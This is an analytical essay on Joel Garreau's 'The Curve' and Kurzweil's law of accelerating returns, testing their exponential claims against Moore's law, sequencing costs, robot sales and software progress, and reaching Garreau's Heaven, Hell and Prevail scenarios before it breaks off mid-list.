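# Joel Garreau's "The Curve" and exponential technological change

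## What Garreau meant by The Curve and what he took from Kurzweil

The Curve is the American journalist Joel Garreau's name for the accelerating, roughly exponential growth in the power of genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology. Garreau, then a reporter and editor at *The Washington Post*, set out the idea in *Radical Evolution* (2005), which reports on people trying to enhance human bodies and minds. Much of the theory behind it came from the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, whose "law of accelerating returns" holds that technological progress speeds up exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next.

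Garreau started by asking why the microprocessor seemed to be changing society less in the 1990s than history had led him to expect. In the book's prologue, *The Future of Human Nature*, he recalls that the Internet, the Web and pocket-sized phones had all arrived within a few years, and that people were arguing over whether this was the biggest thing since the printing press or since fire. Yet the headlines were about peace, prosperity and a White House sex scandal. The railway and the telegraph, by contrast, had created enterprises too large for any family to run, which led to the hierarchical corporation and, in reaction to it, Marxism.

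Garreau's answer, which he qualified with a "perhaps", was that culture and values change more slowly than technology. The 1950s had television, nuclear missiles and mass-produced suburbs but were socially quiet, and the upheaval came in the 1960s. Likewise, the frivolous 1920s, full of new cars and radios, came before the turbulent 1930s. By this reasoning, the upheaval from the 1990s was still to come. Two pairs of decades are weak evidence for a law of history, and the idea is hard to refute because any quiet decade fits it as long as upheaval might follow.

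He also came to think that computers were only part of a larger change. For millennia people had aimed their technologies outward, at food, shelter and distance, but engineers were now aiming them inward, at minds, memories, metabolisms and children. From this he drew the book's three hypotheses, which are that we are riding a curve of exponential change, that this change is unprecedented in human history, and that it is transforming human nature. Measurement can help test the claim of exponential change, but the claim about human nature is harder to test because, as the biologist James Bradley (2007) complained in *Odysseans of the Twenty-First Century*, his review of the book, nobody in it agrees on what human nature is.

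Garreau called the four groups the GRIN technologies, after their initials. Genetics covers reading and altering genes. Robotics makes machines behave more like living things and uses machines to enhance living things, a description Curtis Thompson quotes in another review, *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present* (2007). Information technology covers computers, software and networks. Nanotechnology manipulates matter at the scale of atoms and molecules.

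Garreau wrote that the four fields were "feeding on one another". An experiment in his second chapter, *Be All You Can Be*, illustrates this. Researchers at Duke University placed fine probes beside neurons in the brain of an owl monkey named Belle and sent the signals to two computers, each driving a robotic arm, one of them 600 miles away at MIT. The arms copied the movements she intended. The experiment required brain science, computing and robotics all to be good enough at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who reviewed the book for *Scientific American*, read the claim as more one-sided, saying that information technology improves exponentially and its progress "bleeds over" into the other three fields. Even that claim needs an argument, because cheaper computing speeds up a field only to the extent that computing was holding it back, and a clinical trial still takes as long as patients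 take to get better or worse. Bradley thought that objective data for The Curve existed only for information technology.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so the quantity doubles at a fixed interval, called the doubling time. Something that starts at 100 and grows by 7.2 percent a year reaches about 200 after ten years, 400 after twenty, 800 after thirty and 102,400 after a century. If it gained 10 a year instead, it would reach 1,100 after a century. Each doubling adds slightly more than all the earlier doublings combined. Joshua Foer, reviewing Garreau's book in *The Washington Post*, called The Curve "the compound interest on human ingenuity". The standard example of exponential growth is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Garreau gave the interval as 18 months for the power of information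 technology, and counted nearly thirty doublings by the time he was writing. Thirty doublings multiply a quantity by about a billion.

Garreau based three scenarios on this one curve. Planners use "scenario" to mean a coherent story of one possible future, meant to prepare people rather than to predict what will happen.

- Heaven: technology delivers vast good, and something far grander replaces present-day humanity within two generations.
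- Hell: technology brings catastrophe, perhaps within 25 years.
- Prevail: people shape the effects of technology in unpredictable ways, with many reverses.

For each scenario, Garreau listed observable events that would suggest it was beginning. He also expected enhancement to split people into three classes: the Enhanced, who adopt it; the Naturals, who could have it but decline; and The Rest, who cannot get it.

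### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Garreau openly drew on Kurzweil. Before *Radical Evolution* came out, Edge, a website for essays on science, published a letter he had addressed to the President of the United States. In it he wrote of a "curve of change" and quoted Kurzweil's forecast that progress would appear to "explode into infinity", a phrase from Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). A reviewer for the *San Jose Mercury News* (2005), who covered both *Radical Evolution* and the book Kurzweil published the same year, found that the two shared a premise and dealt with almost the same subjects.

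In a talk that *Partisan Review* printed in its *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil said that every technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving exponentially for a while and then leveling off as it nears its limits. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum. Then the transistor, a different kind of device, allowed the improvement to continue. Kurzweil calls each approach a paradigm and the move from one to the next a paradigm shift. A chain of S-curves, each starting as the one before it flattens, can add up to a continuing exponential. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, similarly describes businesses jumping between technologies, but its S-curves track how many people have adopted a technology rather than how well it performs.

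As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the computing power per $1,000 of 49 well-known calculators and computers, going back to the machines used in the 1890 American census. His list of the technologies behind them, printed in *Partisan Review*, includes electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. On the scale he used, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upward. Kurzweil reported that the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the end of the century.

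So far this is observation, though of machines that Kurzweil picked for their fame. He described the record differently in *Turing's Prophecy*, where he wrote that computing had doubled every 18 months for more than a hundred years and that the chart was "essentially" a straight line. Doubling at that rate for a century multiplies computing power by about 10^20. The formula he fitted to his 49 machines gives an increase of about 10^14.4 between 1900 and 2000, which is several hundred thousand times smaller, and a doubling time that falls from about 4.1 years to 1.2.

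Kurzweil attributes the exponential growth to feedback, which the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* expresses in two equations. V is computing power per unit of cost, and W is the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power, dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is an ordinary exponential, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). To get a shrinking doubling time, Kurzweil adds the assumption that spending on computing also grows exponentially, so that ever more machines contribute to the next round of design.

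The algebra is sound, but the second assumption already contains the conclusion. If knowledge instead accumulates in proportion to the square root of computing power, because the easy discoveries come first, then W grows only as the square of time and its doubling time keeps getting longer. The equations don't establish which assumption is right. The evidence for Kurzweil's is the chart, which is about computers.

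The rest of Kurzweil's argument is extrapolation. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and a sixth technology, probably three-dimensional circuits, to take over. He told the 2000 symposium that there were at least twenty possible replacements and that he could not say which would succeed, though he favoured the carbon nanotube. Four earlier changes of technology make another plausible, but they do not guarantee that it will come on time or that the new technology will start out as fast as the old one left off. Kurzweil then extended the graphs into the new century, and in the 2001 essay he predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049.

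Kurzweil's largest step is to extend the law from computing to technology as a whole, and then to evolution. He cited some other measurements, including the speed of DNA sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. But his broadest claim was that the overall pace of technical progress, which he calls the paradigm shift rate, was doubling about every ten years. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* he conceded that this rate is "harder to measure". The support for it is mostly a list of milestones at ever shorter intervals, from the first cells to the World Wide Web. Garreau gives a similar list.

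The extrapolation ends at The Singularity, a supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast to comprehend. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil still expects it in 2045, and an AI able to do everything a human can by 2029. The term comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function goes to infinity. An exponential has no such point, and Kurzweil acknowledges that growth rates would stay finite and that the break would exist only for people with present-day minds. He also told a 2002 panel, *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, that the "knee of the curve" was arriving in many fields at once. But an exponential has no knee. The apparent bend depends on the scale of the axes, and people in 1900 or 1950 could have drawn a graph that placed it in their own time.

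### Twenty years in eight, fifty in fourteen

In his prologue, Garreau writes that change is speeding up so fast, "some claim", that the last 20 years are a guide to at best the next 8. "By the same arithmetic", the last 50 years are a guide to perhaps the next 14. He does not say who made the estimates or show the arithmetic, but it is possible to work out what it would have to be.

Take the figures to mean that the past T years held as much change as the next s years will. Let the rate of change grow as e^(kt), with t = 0 today, so that the doubling time is D = ln 2/k. The change over the past T years is then (1 − e^(−kT))/k, and the change over the next s years is (e^(ks) − 1)/k. Setting them equal gives

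s = ln(2 − e^(−kT))/k.

The expression in brackets stays below 2 for any T, so s is always less than ln 2/k, which is one doubling time. On a steady exponential, the next doubling period therefore brings at least as much change as the entire past.

| Doubling time of the rate of change | The last 20 years match the next | The last 50 years match the next |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
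| 10 years | 8.1 years | 9.8 years |
| 15 years | 10.2 years | 13.9 years |

Kurzweil's ten-year doubling time gives almost exactly Garreau's figure of 8 years, but it cannot give his figure of 14. A doubling time of about 15 years gives the 14 but changes the 8 to 10. The two figures therefore do not come from one steady exponential. A shrinking doubling time does not reconcile them either. If the rate had doubled every 15 years until now and doubled every 6 years from now on, the next 8 years would match the last 20, but the next 14 would bring 1.8 times as much change as the last 50.

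The 14 may have come from Kurzweil by another route. He told the 2002 panel that the twentieth century amounted to about 20 years of progress at today's rate, and that the next 14 years would bring another 20. With a ten-year doubling time, nearly all of a century's change falls in its second half, so somebody could fairly have shortened this to "the last fifty years equal the next fourteen". But Kurzweil's own numbers are rough. Smooth growth at that rate makes the century worth 14.4 years of progress at today's rate, and delivers the next 20 years' worth in about 12.5. He was even less precise in a talk summarized in Long Now's *Escape velocity*, where he recommended the last 20 years as a guide to the next 10, which happens to be the figure that would have fitted Garreau's 14.

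The rule of thumb also fails over longer periods. Foer took The Curve to mean that the past thousand years are the best guide to the next hundred, but with a ten-year doubling time, the past thousand years contain only as much progress as the next ten. Kurzweil claimed that this century would bring about 20,000 years of progress *at today's rate*. Without "at today's rate", his claim becomes a comparison with history that the mathematics rules out.

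The 18-month row of the table is Moore's law. If change in general doubled at that rate, the next year and a half would bring as much change as the last fifty years, which run from before the moon landing to the Web. Nobody in the book claims that, so Garreau's figures of 8 and 14 years cannot come from the doubling of computer power, for which there were data. They require the much slower doubling of progress as a whole, for which Kurzweil had a list of milestones and an estimate of about ten years.

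## The measured trends, in 2005 and since

Garreau had his own list of milestones, which Thompson copies from page 58 of the book. It begins with the 4 billion years that multicellular organisms took to form and ends with the 20 years between the moon landing and the Information Age. Dividing each interval by the next shows how quickly they shrink.

| Milestone | Years it took | Previous interval divided by this one |
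|---|---|---|
| Multicellular organisms | 4 billion | |
| First mammals | 400 million | 10 |
| First monkeys | 150 million | 2.7 |
| Hominids | 30 million | 5 |
| Walking upright | 16 million | 1.9 |
| Cave painting | 4 million | 4 |
| Permanent settlements | 10,000 | 400 |
| Writing | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| Roman Empire | 4,000 | 1 |
| Industrial Age | 1,800 | 2.2 |
| Moon landing | 169 | 10.7 |
| Information Age | 20 | 8.5 |

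The gaps in Garreau's list never lengthen, but the factor by which they shrink ranges from 1 (no change) to 400, so the list gives no steady rate. The factor of 400 also depends heavily on the date of the first cave paintings, which Garreau's intervals put at about 20,000 years ago. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis dates rock art to about 36,000 years ago, which would lower the factor to about 150.

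Even if the gaps between Garreau's milestones had shrunk by a constant factor, the curve would not have been exponential. On an exponential curve, with milestones marking equal amounts of change and the first gap covering one doubling, the twelfth gap would be about a ninth of the first. Garreau's twelfth gap is one two-hundred-millionth of his first. Gaps that keep shrinking by a constant factor add up to a finite time, so infinitely many milestones would fall before a fixed date. The average factor in Garreau's list is 5.7. If the list continued from 1989 at that rate, the next gaps would be 3.5 years and seven months, and all the remaining milestones would fall by 1993, twelve years before the book appeared.

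The shrinking gaps may also come from how people remember the past. Modis, playing devil's advocate against his own work, pointed out that recent events are easier to notice and fewer old ones stay in collective memory, which he thought could explain the whole pattern. Suppose historians recall as many milestones from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before that, and as many again from the nine thousand before that. The gaps will then shrink toward the present even if the real pace of change has never altered. A friend told Modis that he should have counted Facebook, which she thought as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, had already asked whether such trends were predictive models or a game of connect-the-dots.

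Kurzweil answered that the choice of events did not matter. He plotted fifteen lists, some from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration in all of them together. Using many lists addresses the charge that he picked convenient events, but it does not rule out a bias that every compiler shared. Modis, who had collected the lists, said that only twelve of the fifteen were independent. Modis had supplied the dates for one himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and a biology professor had posted one of the weaker ones online as a class assignment. Only Sagan's list covered the whole span from the big bang with its own dates.

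The blogger Kevin Drum extended the chart's line into the future. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called this extension "utterly invalid" because both axes were logarithmic. He wrote that the only point of such graphs was to show that there had been acceleration.

Modis accepted the acceleration for the sake of argument and asked what curve it followed. He grouped 302 events into 28 clusters and fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, in which growth is proportional to the amount already achieved and also to the amount still to come:

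X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the S-curve is almost exactly an exponential. Modis calculated that the two differ by only 15 percent when the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, so early data can't show which curve a process is on.

The forecasts were easier to tell apart. The exponential fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then predicted one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. The S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. A later fit, in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), used 27 milestones and placed 1990 almost exactly at the halfway point. The exponential forecast has failed. The S-curve's next milestone isn't due until 2033, but the large AI models that came into wide use after 2022 look like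 a milestone about a decade early. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that Modis's faith in S-curves deserves the same scrutiny as Kurzweil's faith in exponentials, and Modis's forecast for computer chips is a good case to examine.

### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, originally made his observation about cost. Putting more components on a chip spread the cost of the silicon and the package, but past a certain point too many chips came out faulty. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) wrote that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

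Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) worked out where the growth had come from. Between 1959 and 1975 the number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly the use of space that earlier designs had used for insulation and wiring. Little of that space remained, and he thought designers could gain at most another factor of four from it. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. One of Kurzweil's S-curves had flattened without a replacement, and exponential growth continued at half its former rate.

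Neither paper contains the 18-month doubling that Garreau expected to continue "for as far as the eye can see". Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore’s Law* traces the 18-month figure to Intel executive David House, and according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, Moore denied saying it.

Eighteen months is about right as an average, though. The number of transistors on a chip grew from one in 1959 to 592 million on an Intel Itanium 2 in 2004. That is 29 doublings in 45 years, or one every 18.5 months, which also matches Garreau's "nearly thirty". But the first sixteen doublings took sixteen years, and the other thirteen took twenty-nine years, or about 26 months each. Anyone projecting forward from 2005 should have used the later pace.

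Over the 21 years from 2005 to 2026, doubling every 18 months multiplies a quantity by about 16,000, while doubling every 24 months multiplies it by about 1,400. Nvidia's leading chips from 2005 and 2026 allow a direct comparison. The graphics processor in its 2005 flagship had 302 million transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce 7800 GTX hits store shelves, really*. Its die, the piece of silicon that holds the transistors, measured 333 square millimeters, according to TechPowerUp's *GeForce 7800 GTX*. Nvidia says its 2026 AI processor, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors on two linked dies. Each die measures about 800 square millimeters, near the largest size that factories can make, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026).

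| Measure | 2005 | 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor | 302 million | 336 billion | 1,110-fold | 25 months |
| Transistors per die | 302 million | 168 billion | 560-fold | 28 months |
| Transistors per square millimeter | 0.9 million | 210 million | 230-fold | 32 months |

Moore's two-year figure has held up well if the whole processor counts as one chip, but much of the growth came from using nearly five times as much silicon. Kurzweil measured computing per dollar, and the price has also risen. The 2005 card listed at $600, and Rubin costs data centers many times that. At Garreau's pace the 2026 processor would need about 5 trillion transistors. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, reached 2.6 trillion in 2020, but only by making one processor out of almost an entire silicon wafer.

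Growth in transistor counts has slowed further in the latest generation. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell, the design Nvidia announced in 2024, a doubling time of nearly three years. Yet ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia rates Rubin at three and a half times Blackwell's speed for training AI with numbers stored in four bits. "The power of information technology" can therefore grow much faster than the transistor count, but only on work that can be done at such low precision.

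In 2012 Modis expected Moore's law to follow an S-curve and level off by the late 2020s, with less than an eightfold increase still to come. His marker for that year was Intel's Poulson processor, which had 3.1 billion transistors, so the ceiling would have been about 25 billion. Transistor scaling did slow, as he expected, but his ceiling was far too low. Apple's M3 Ultra, a 2025 processor for desktop computers, had 184 billion transistors on two joined dies.

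Processor clock speeds also stopped growing exponentially at about the time the book came out. In 1965 Moore had noted that smaller components could run faster without producing more heat per unit of area. This stopped being true around 2005, because very small transistors leak current. Intel was selling a 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 in late 2004, and twenty years later its fastest desktop processor peaked at 6.2 gigahertz, about 60 percent faster. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* lists microprocessor clock speed among the series Kurzweil had plotted as evidence for his law.

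Designers responded by making processors do more things at once. Nvidia's 2005 chip had 24 units for coloring pixels and 8 for handling shapes. Rubin has 224 multiprocessors containing 896 units specialized for the matrix multiplication that neural networks depend on. Parallel hardware speeds up only work that programmers can split into pieces, and neural network computations split unusually well. Programs that must finish each step before starting the next have gained far less since 2005.

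Keeping up even the two-year pace took a growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) treated the growth rate of chip density as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The growth rate had stayed at roughly 35 percent a year since the early 1970s while research effort had risen about 18-fold, so each researcher was contributing about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as at the start.

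Kurzweil's feedback argument is that better chips make the next ones easier to design. Chip designers did use better computers, but the industry still needed an exponentially growing research budget just to keep the growth rate constant, which complicates his argument. Moore's law itself may be part of the reason companies kept spending. The Computer History Museum calls the prediction self-fulfilling, and a company that expects its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years has a strong reason to do the same. This competition can last for decades, but only if customers will pay for it.

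Since about 2010 the steepest curve in computing has been the amount of calculation used to train the largest AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these figures, estimated in 2024 that it was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate it doubles every five or six months, about three times as fast as Garreau's version of Moore's law. Most of the growth came from higher spending. Epoch AI also found that the cost of training the leading models had been rising about 2.4-fold a year, so better hardware, longer training runs and everything else together contributed less than a doubling each year. Spending can't grow at that rate for long before it exceeds what any company, and eventually any economy, can afford. Still, the calculation used in training grew much faster in the 2010s and early 2020s than anything Garreau had projected from chips.

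### Genetics, robotics and nanotechnology

Genetics also had objective data, contrary to Bradley's objection that only information technology did. Kurzweil had already plotted the growth of GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, and since 2001 the US National Human Genome Research Institute had been recording the cost of sequencing at the centers it funded.

The institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in September 2001 and about $7 million in late 2007, so it halved about every 19 months, close to Garreau's rate. Laboratories then switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, and the cost halved every eight months, to about $1,250 by late 2015. Over the next six and a half years it halved only every five years, falling to about $525. Manufacturers have since quoted much lower prices, but these usually leave out some costs that the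 institute counted.

For fourteen years, the cost of reading genes fell exponentially, at least as fast as Moore's law. In the middle of that period, a new technology took over from an old one, as Kurzweil said it would. But Bradley, a biologist, warned that people who think of DNA as a blueprint or a computer program expect knowledge of the genome to turn quickly into cures. Sequencing alone does not explain how genes act through proteins, cells and their surroundings.

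Drug development supports his view. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in all. They named the trend Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backward. They attributed it partly to more cautious regulators and to the need for a new drug to improve on all the successful ones before it. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Ringel and colleagues found that the decline had ended around 2010 and that productivity had since recovered somewhat. Still, drug output per dollar had kept falling through a decade in which sequencing became more than a thousand times cheaper.

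Those sixty years of decline are as regular as many of the trends Kurzweil collected, but in the opposite direction. The *Review of Kurzweil* accuses him of cherry-picking, saying he left out plenty of technologies that had violated his law. Drug development is a particularly damaging omission because he and Garreau's other interviewees expected longer, healthier lives to be among The Curve's main benefits.

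The longest data series in robotics is for sales. According to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, factories installed about 120,000 industrial robots in 2005 and 542,000 in 2024. That is growth of about 8 percent a year, or a doubling every nine years, which is much slower than a doubling every 18 months. Installations fell by about half in the financial crisis of 2009 and barely changed from 2021 to 2024. Sales are a poor guide to ability, however, since a factory might buy one good robot where it once needed two bad ones.

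Nanotechnology is the hardest of the four to measure, and Bradley's objection still holds for it as a separate field. Kurzweil used citations in nanotechnology research, which show how active scientists were but not what they could build. The best physical record of work at this scale is the 230-fold rise in transistor density since 2005, but including it here would count the chip industry's results twice. The idea that most excited Garreau's sources, building large objects atom by atom, has not led to a product that can be tracked.

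Only two of the four fields have a record that fits The Curve. In information technology, the number of transistors on a chip has grown roughly exponentially since 1959, but at about half its original rate since the late 1970s. In genetics, the cost of sequencing fit The Curve from 2001 until about 2015.

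## How one curve leads to three scenarios

Even if genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology had all kept to The Curve, that alone would not make people immortal or extinct. The step from exponential growth to Heaven or Hell takes three premises:

1. Technology grows exponentially.
2. The growth continues until change becomes too fast to comprehend.
3. Society changes as fast as technology does.

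If all three claims are true, human life in its present form will end soon. Kurzweil, Garreau's main spokesman for Heaven, accepts all three and thinks the result will be good. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and the spokesman for Hell, also accepts them but thinks the result will be bad. Lanier, who speaks for Prevail, rejects the third claim and sometimes doubts the first.

Joy had only recently accepted the first premise. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) explained that until 1999 he had expected Moore's law to run into physical limits around 2010. Then a physicist told him that electronics built from individual molecules had become practical, and he extended his forecast by decades. By 2030, he wrote, machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That would take about twenty doublings, or one every 18 months. Molecular electronics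 never replaced silicon transistors, which chipmakers kept shrinking, but at a slower pace.

Joy feared self-replication most. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, an engineered germ or a microscopic robot could copy itself, and he thought small groups would be able to build one without large facilities or rare materials. This kind of Hell could happen without all three premises being true. An engineered plague could kill most of humanity while technology was still comprehensible, and a society that adapts slowly would be more vulnerable to it. Rejecting the third premise therefore weakens the case for Heaven more than the case for Hell.

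Neither Kurzweil nor Joy was as fatalistic as the scenario he represents. In both scenarios, as Thompson notes, the future is an unstoppable extension of evolution. But in *One Half of an Argument* (2001), Kurzweil wrote that he thought the acceleration was inevitable, but not any particular story of the century. His earlier reply to Joy, *Promise and Peril* (2000), likewise treated the technologies as inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight. Joy thought people could still change course. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies, and cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as proof that it could work. If the world took Joy's advice and it succeeded, the result would be the Prevail scenario.

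### Lanier's ramp

In chapter 6, *Prevail*, Garreau starts from two principles: humans have a history of muddling through when defeat looks certain, and they do so because ordinary people rise to the occasion, as the British did against Nazi Germany. Lanier adds that even if technology advances exponentially, people can still shape its effects in unpredictable ways. As an analogy, Garreau cites the followers of Malthus, who projected that industrial growth would end in starvation, but the problem turned out to be obesity.

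Humanity's record of muddling through is weaker evidence than it looks, because a species that had failed would have left nobody to write the history. Garreau and Joy both quote a remark they credit to Churchill, that Americans do the right thing once they have tried everything else. Garreau finds it reassuring, but Joy warned that waiting so long this time "may be to lose the chance to do it at all".

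Lanier measures progress by what he calls a ramp of connection between people, which runs from spoken language through writing, drama, printing, the telephone and the Internet. He looks for groups doing interesting new things and doesn't count the inventions themselves. Garreau's most serious example is the Philippines in 2000 and 2001, where protesters used cell phones to assemble within half an hour and helped drive President Joseph Estrada from office. Lanier believed that the ramp was demonstrable but gradual, and told Garreau, "I am not saying it's accelerating."

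Lanier's list of inventions has the same shrinking gaps as Garreau's milestones. Speech came tens of thousands of years before writing, writing more than four thousand years before the printing press, and the telephone only about 115 years before the Web, so counting inventions would reproduce The Curve. Lanier avoids this by counting group behavior, but he gives no unit for it. He argued that anything people can measure can't be all that complex, yet he also defended his ramp as resting on "a real measurable achievement", whether people have understood each other. Bradley thought the ramp would have to touch people in ways qualitatively different from phones, iPods and BlackBerries before anyone could tell whether it gave their lives meaning.

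Still, a steady ramp is compatible with exponential technology. Let technological power be P = P₀e^(kt), and suppose that each doubling of power adds the same amount to human connection. Connection then grows with the logarithm of power, and since ln P = ln P₀ + kt, it rises in a straight line over time. The assumption is plausible, since a network a thousand times faster doesn't bring its users a thousand times closer. Lanier offered no evidence for this particular formula, but his ramp requires some diminishing return of this kind.

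Garreau suggests in the prologue that culture lags technology, but a constant lag would not be enough to reject the third premise. If society always trails technology by L years, its level is P₀e^(k(t−L)), which doubles as often as technology does, so the lag delays the upheaval without slowing it.

Garreau lists two "critical uncertainties" for Prevail. One is whether The Curves of change are accelerating smoothly or could unexpectedly slow, reverse or stop. The other is whether The Curves will produce a smooth curve of change in human culture. Together, these uncertainties give four possibilities.

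| | Culture follows technology | Culture goes its own way |
|---|---|---|
| The Curve stays smooth | Heaven or Hell | Prevail, in Lanier's main version |
| The Curve slows, reverses or stops | Technology and culture falter together | Prevail, with slower technology |

Neither uncertainty distinguishes Heaven from Hell. They also don't concern whether anyone chose the outcome, although Garreau writes that the big difference in Prevail is that humans are "picking and choosing their futures in an effective manner".

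Bostrom counted five scenarios in his Scientific American review, *The Future of Humankind*, but could not tell whether Garreau meant them all as separate possibilities. Besides Heaven, Hell and Prevail, he listed a Curve Scenario, in which The Curve simply continues, and a Singularity Scenario, in which it leads to a greater-than-human intelligence that improves itself.

The three premises explain most of this. The Curve Scenario is the first premise, and the Singularity Scenario is the first two. Both are stages on the way to Heaven or Hell, not alternatives to them. Prevail fits less neatly. It can share the Curve Scenario's exponential growth, but it is hard to see how society could still develop at its own pace after a self-improving superintelligence arrived. Lanier seems to have seen this, since his version of Prevail never reaches a Singularity. He therefore rejects the second premise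 too. People might also muddle through to something much like Heaven, and Garreau says that the real future usually combines all the scenarios.

Bostrom also complained that Garreau's Hell scenario mixes fears of extinction with fears for human dignity. The premises don't separate the two, because they concern only how much changes and how fast.

### The dispute over software

Lanier doubted the first premise mostly because of software. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he wrote that software had a "reverse Moore's Law", becoming slower and more bloated as processors became faster. His new laptop took all night to index its files for searching, although it was faster in every way than the one he had ten years earlier, which took an hour.

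Lanier gave several reasons. In many programs, the work grows faster than the data. If a program compares every item with every other, for example, doubling the data quadruples the work, so a computer twice as fast still takes twice as long. Some parts of a machine also improve faster than others, and the slow parts hold up the rest. Old code accumulates, and programmers in a hurry make it worse. Above all, he argued, software is brittle and "breaks before it bends". He joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the superintelligent robots.

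Joy had also spent his career trying to make software reliable, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He thought people who could not build dependable systems should not build self-replicating ones. The joke is reassuring only if the robots crash before they do any damage.

Kurzweil replied that people remembered old computers as faster than they were, and that software felt slow because users kept demanding more from it. His main example was speech recognition. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that could recognize 1,000 words. By 2001, $50 bought one that could recognize 100,000, more accurately and in continuous speech. Lanier had already conceded that speech recognition was an exception and had improved.

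It was also unusual by Kurzweil's own estimate. The number of words per dollar rose 10,000-fold in the 15 or 16 years from 1985 to the turn of the century. That is 13.3 doublings, or one about every 13 or 14 months. Kurzweil estimated that software in general doubled only every six years, which would have produced about a sixfold gain in the same period.

The two figures measure different things, however. Garreau reports the six-year estimate as a doubling of software's "value", but Kurzweil wrote about the productivity of software developers. Three or four of his programmers could do in a few months what, 25 years earlier, had taken a dozen or more at least a year. That works out to a doubling about every six years. The price of a program can fall much faster than the effort of writing it, because each extra copy costs almost nothing. A vocabulary a hundred times larger is also not a hundred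 times as useful, because the thousand most common words make up most of what people say. Even by Kurzweil's account, software was improving far more slowly than the hardware it ran on.

The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the idea of The Singularity, told Garreau that if programmers were still "plunking around with software in 2012 or 2015", it would be a really bad sign for anyone expecting a Singularity soon. A good sign would be large networks that learned from experience to coordinate difficult tasks such as air traffic control.

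In 2015 neural networks had become good at recognizing images and speech, but people still wrote nearly all software by hand, and human controllers directed air traffic, as they do today. Vinge's marker correctly indicated that no Singularity was close in 2005, but it didn't cover what might happen after 2015, and programming has since changed a great deal. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed did double, which would take six years at Kurzweil's rate, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

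AI has not removed all of Lanier's difficulties. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) compares models on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them. The best score was 49.1 percent. Garreau reports that Lanier's critics expected people to stop writing software line by line and grow it instead. Developers do now grow AI models by training them on data, but those models mostly produce ordinary code, line by line.

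Kurzweil's position in this dispute has held up somewhat better than Lanier's. Lanier had seen no evidence that Moore's law could outrun the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and faster chips alone were not enough. But the achievement that mattered most was the large neural network, and Kurzweil's reply had named neural networks among the methods that could make software more complex without making it more brittle. He was less accurate in expecting the ideas to come largely from detailed study of the brain.

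### The warning signs of Prevail

Chapter 6 ends with nine early warning signs that the world is entering Prevail. Three are about technical slowdown:

- Technologies that once looked inevitable take much longer than expected.
- Moore's law hits physical limits and stops being a reliable guide.
- Software holds back the growth of computing power.

Five are about deliberate restraint:

- Resistance to The Curve has an effect worldwide.
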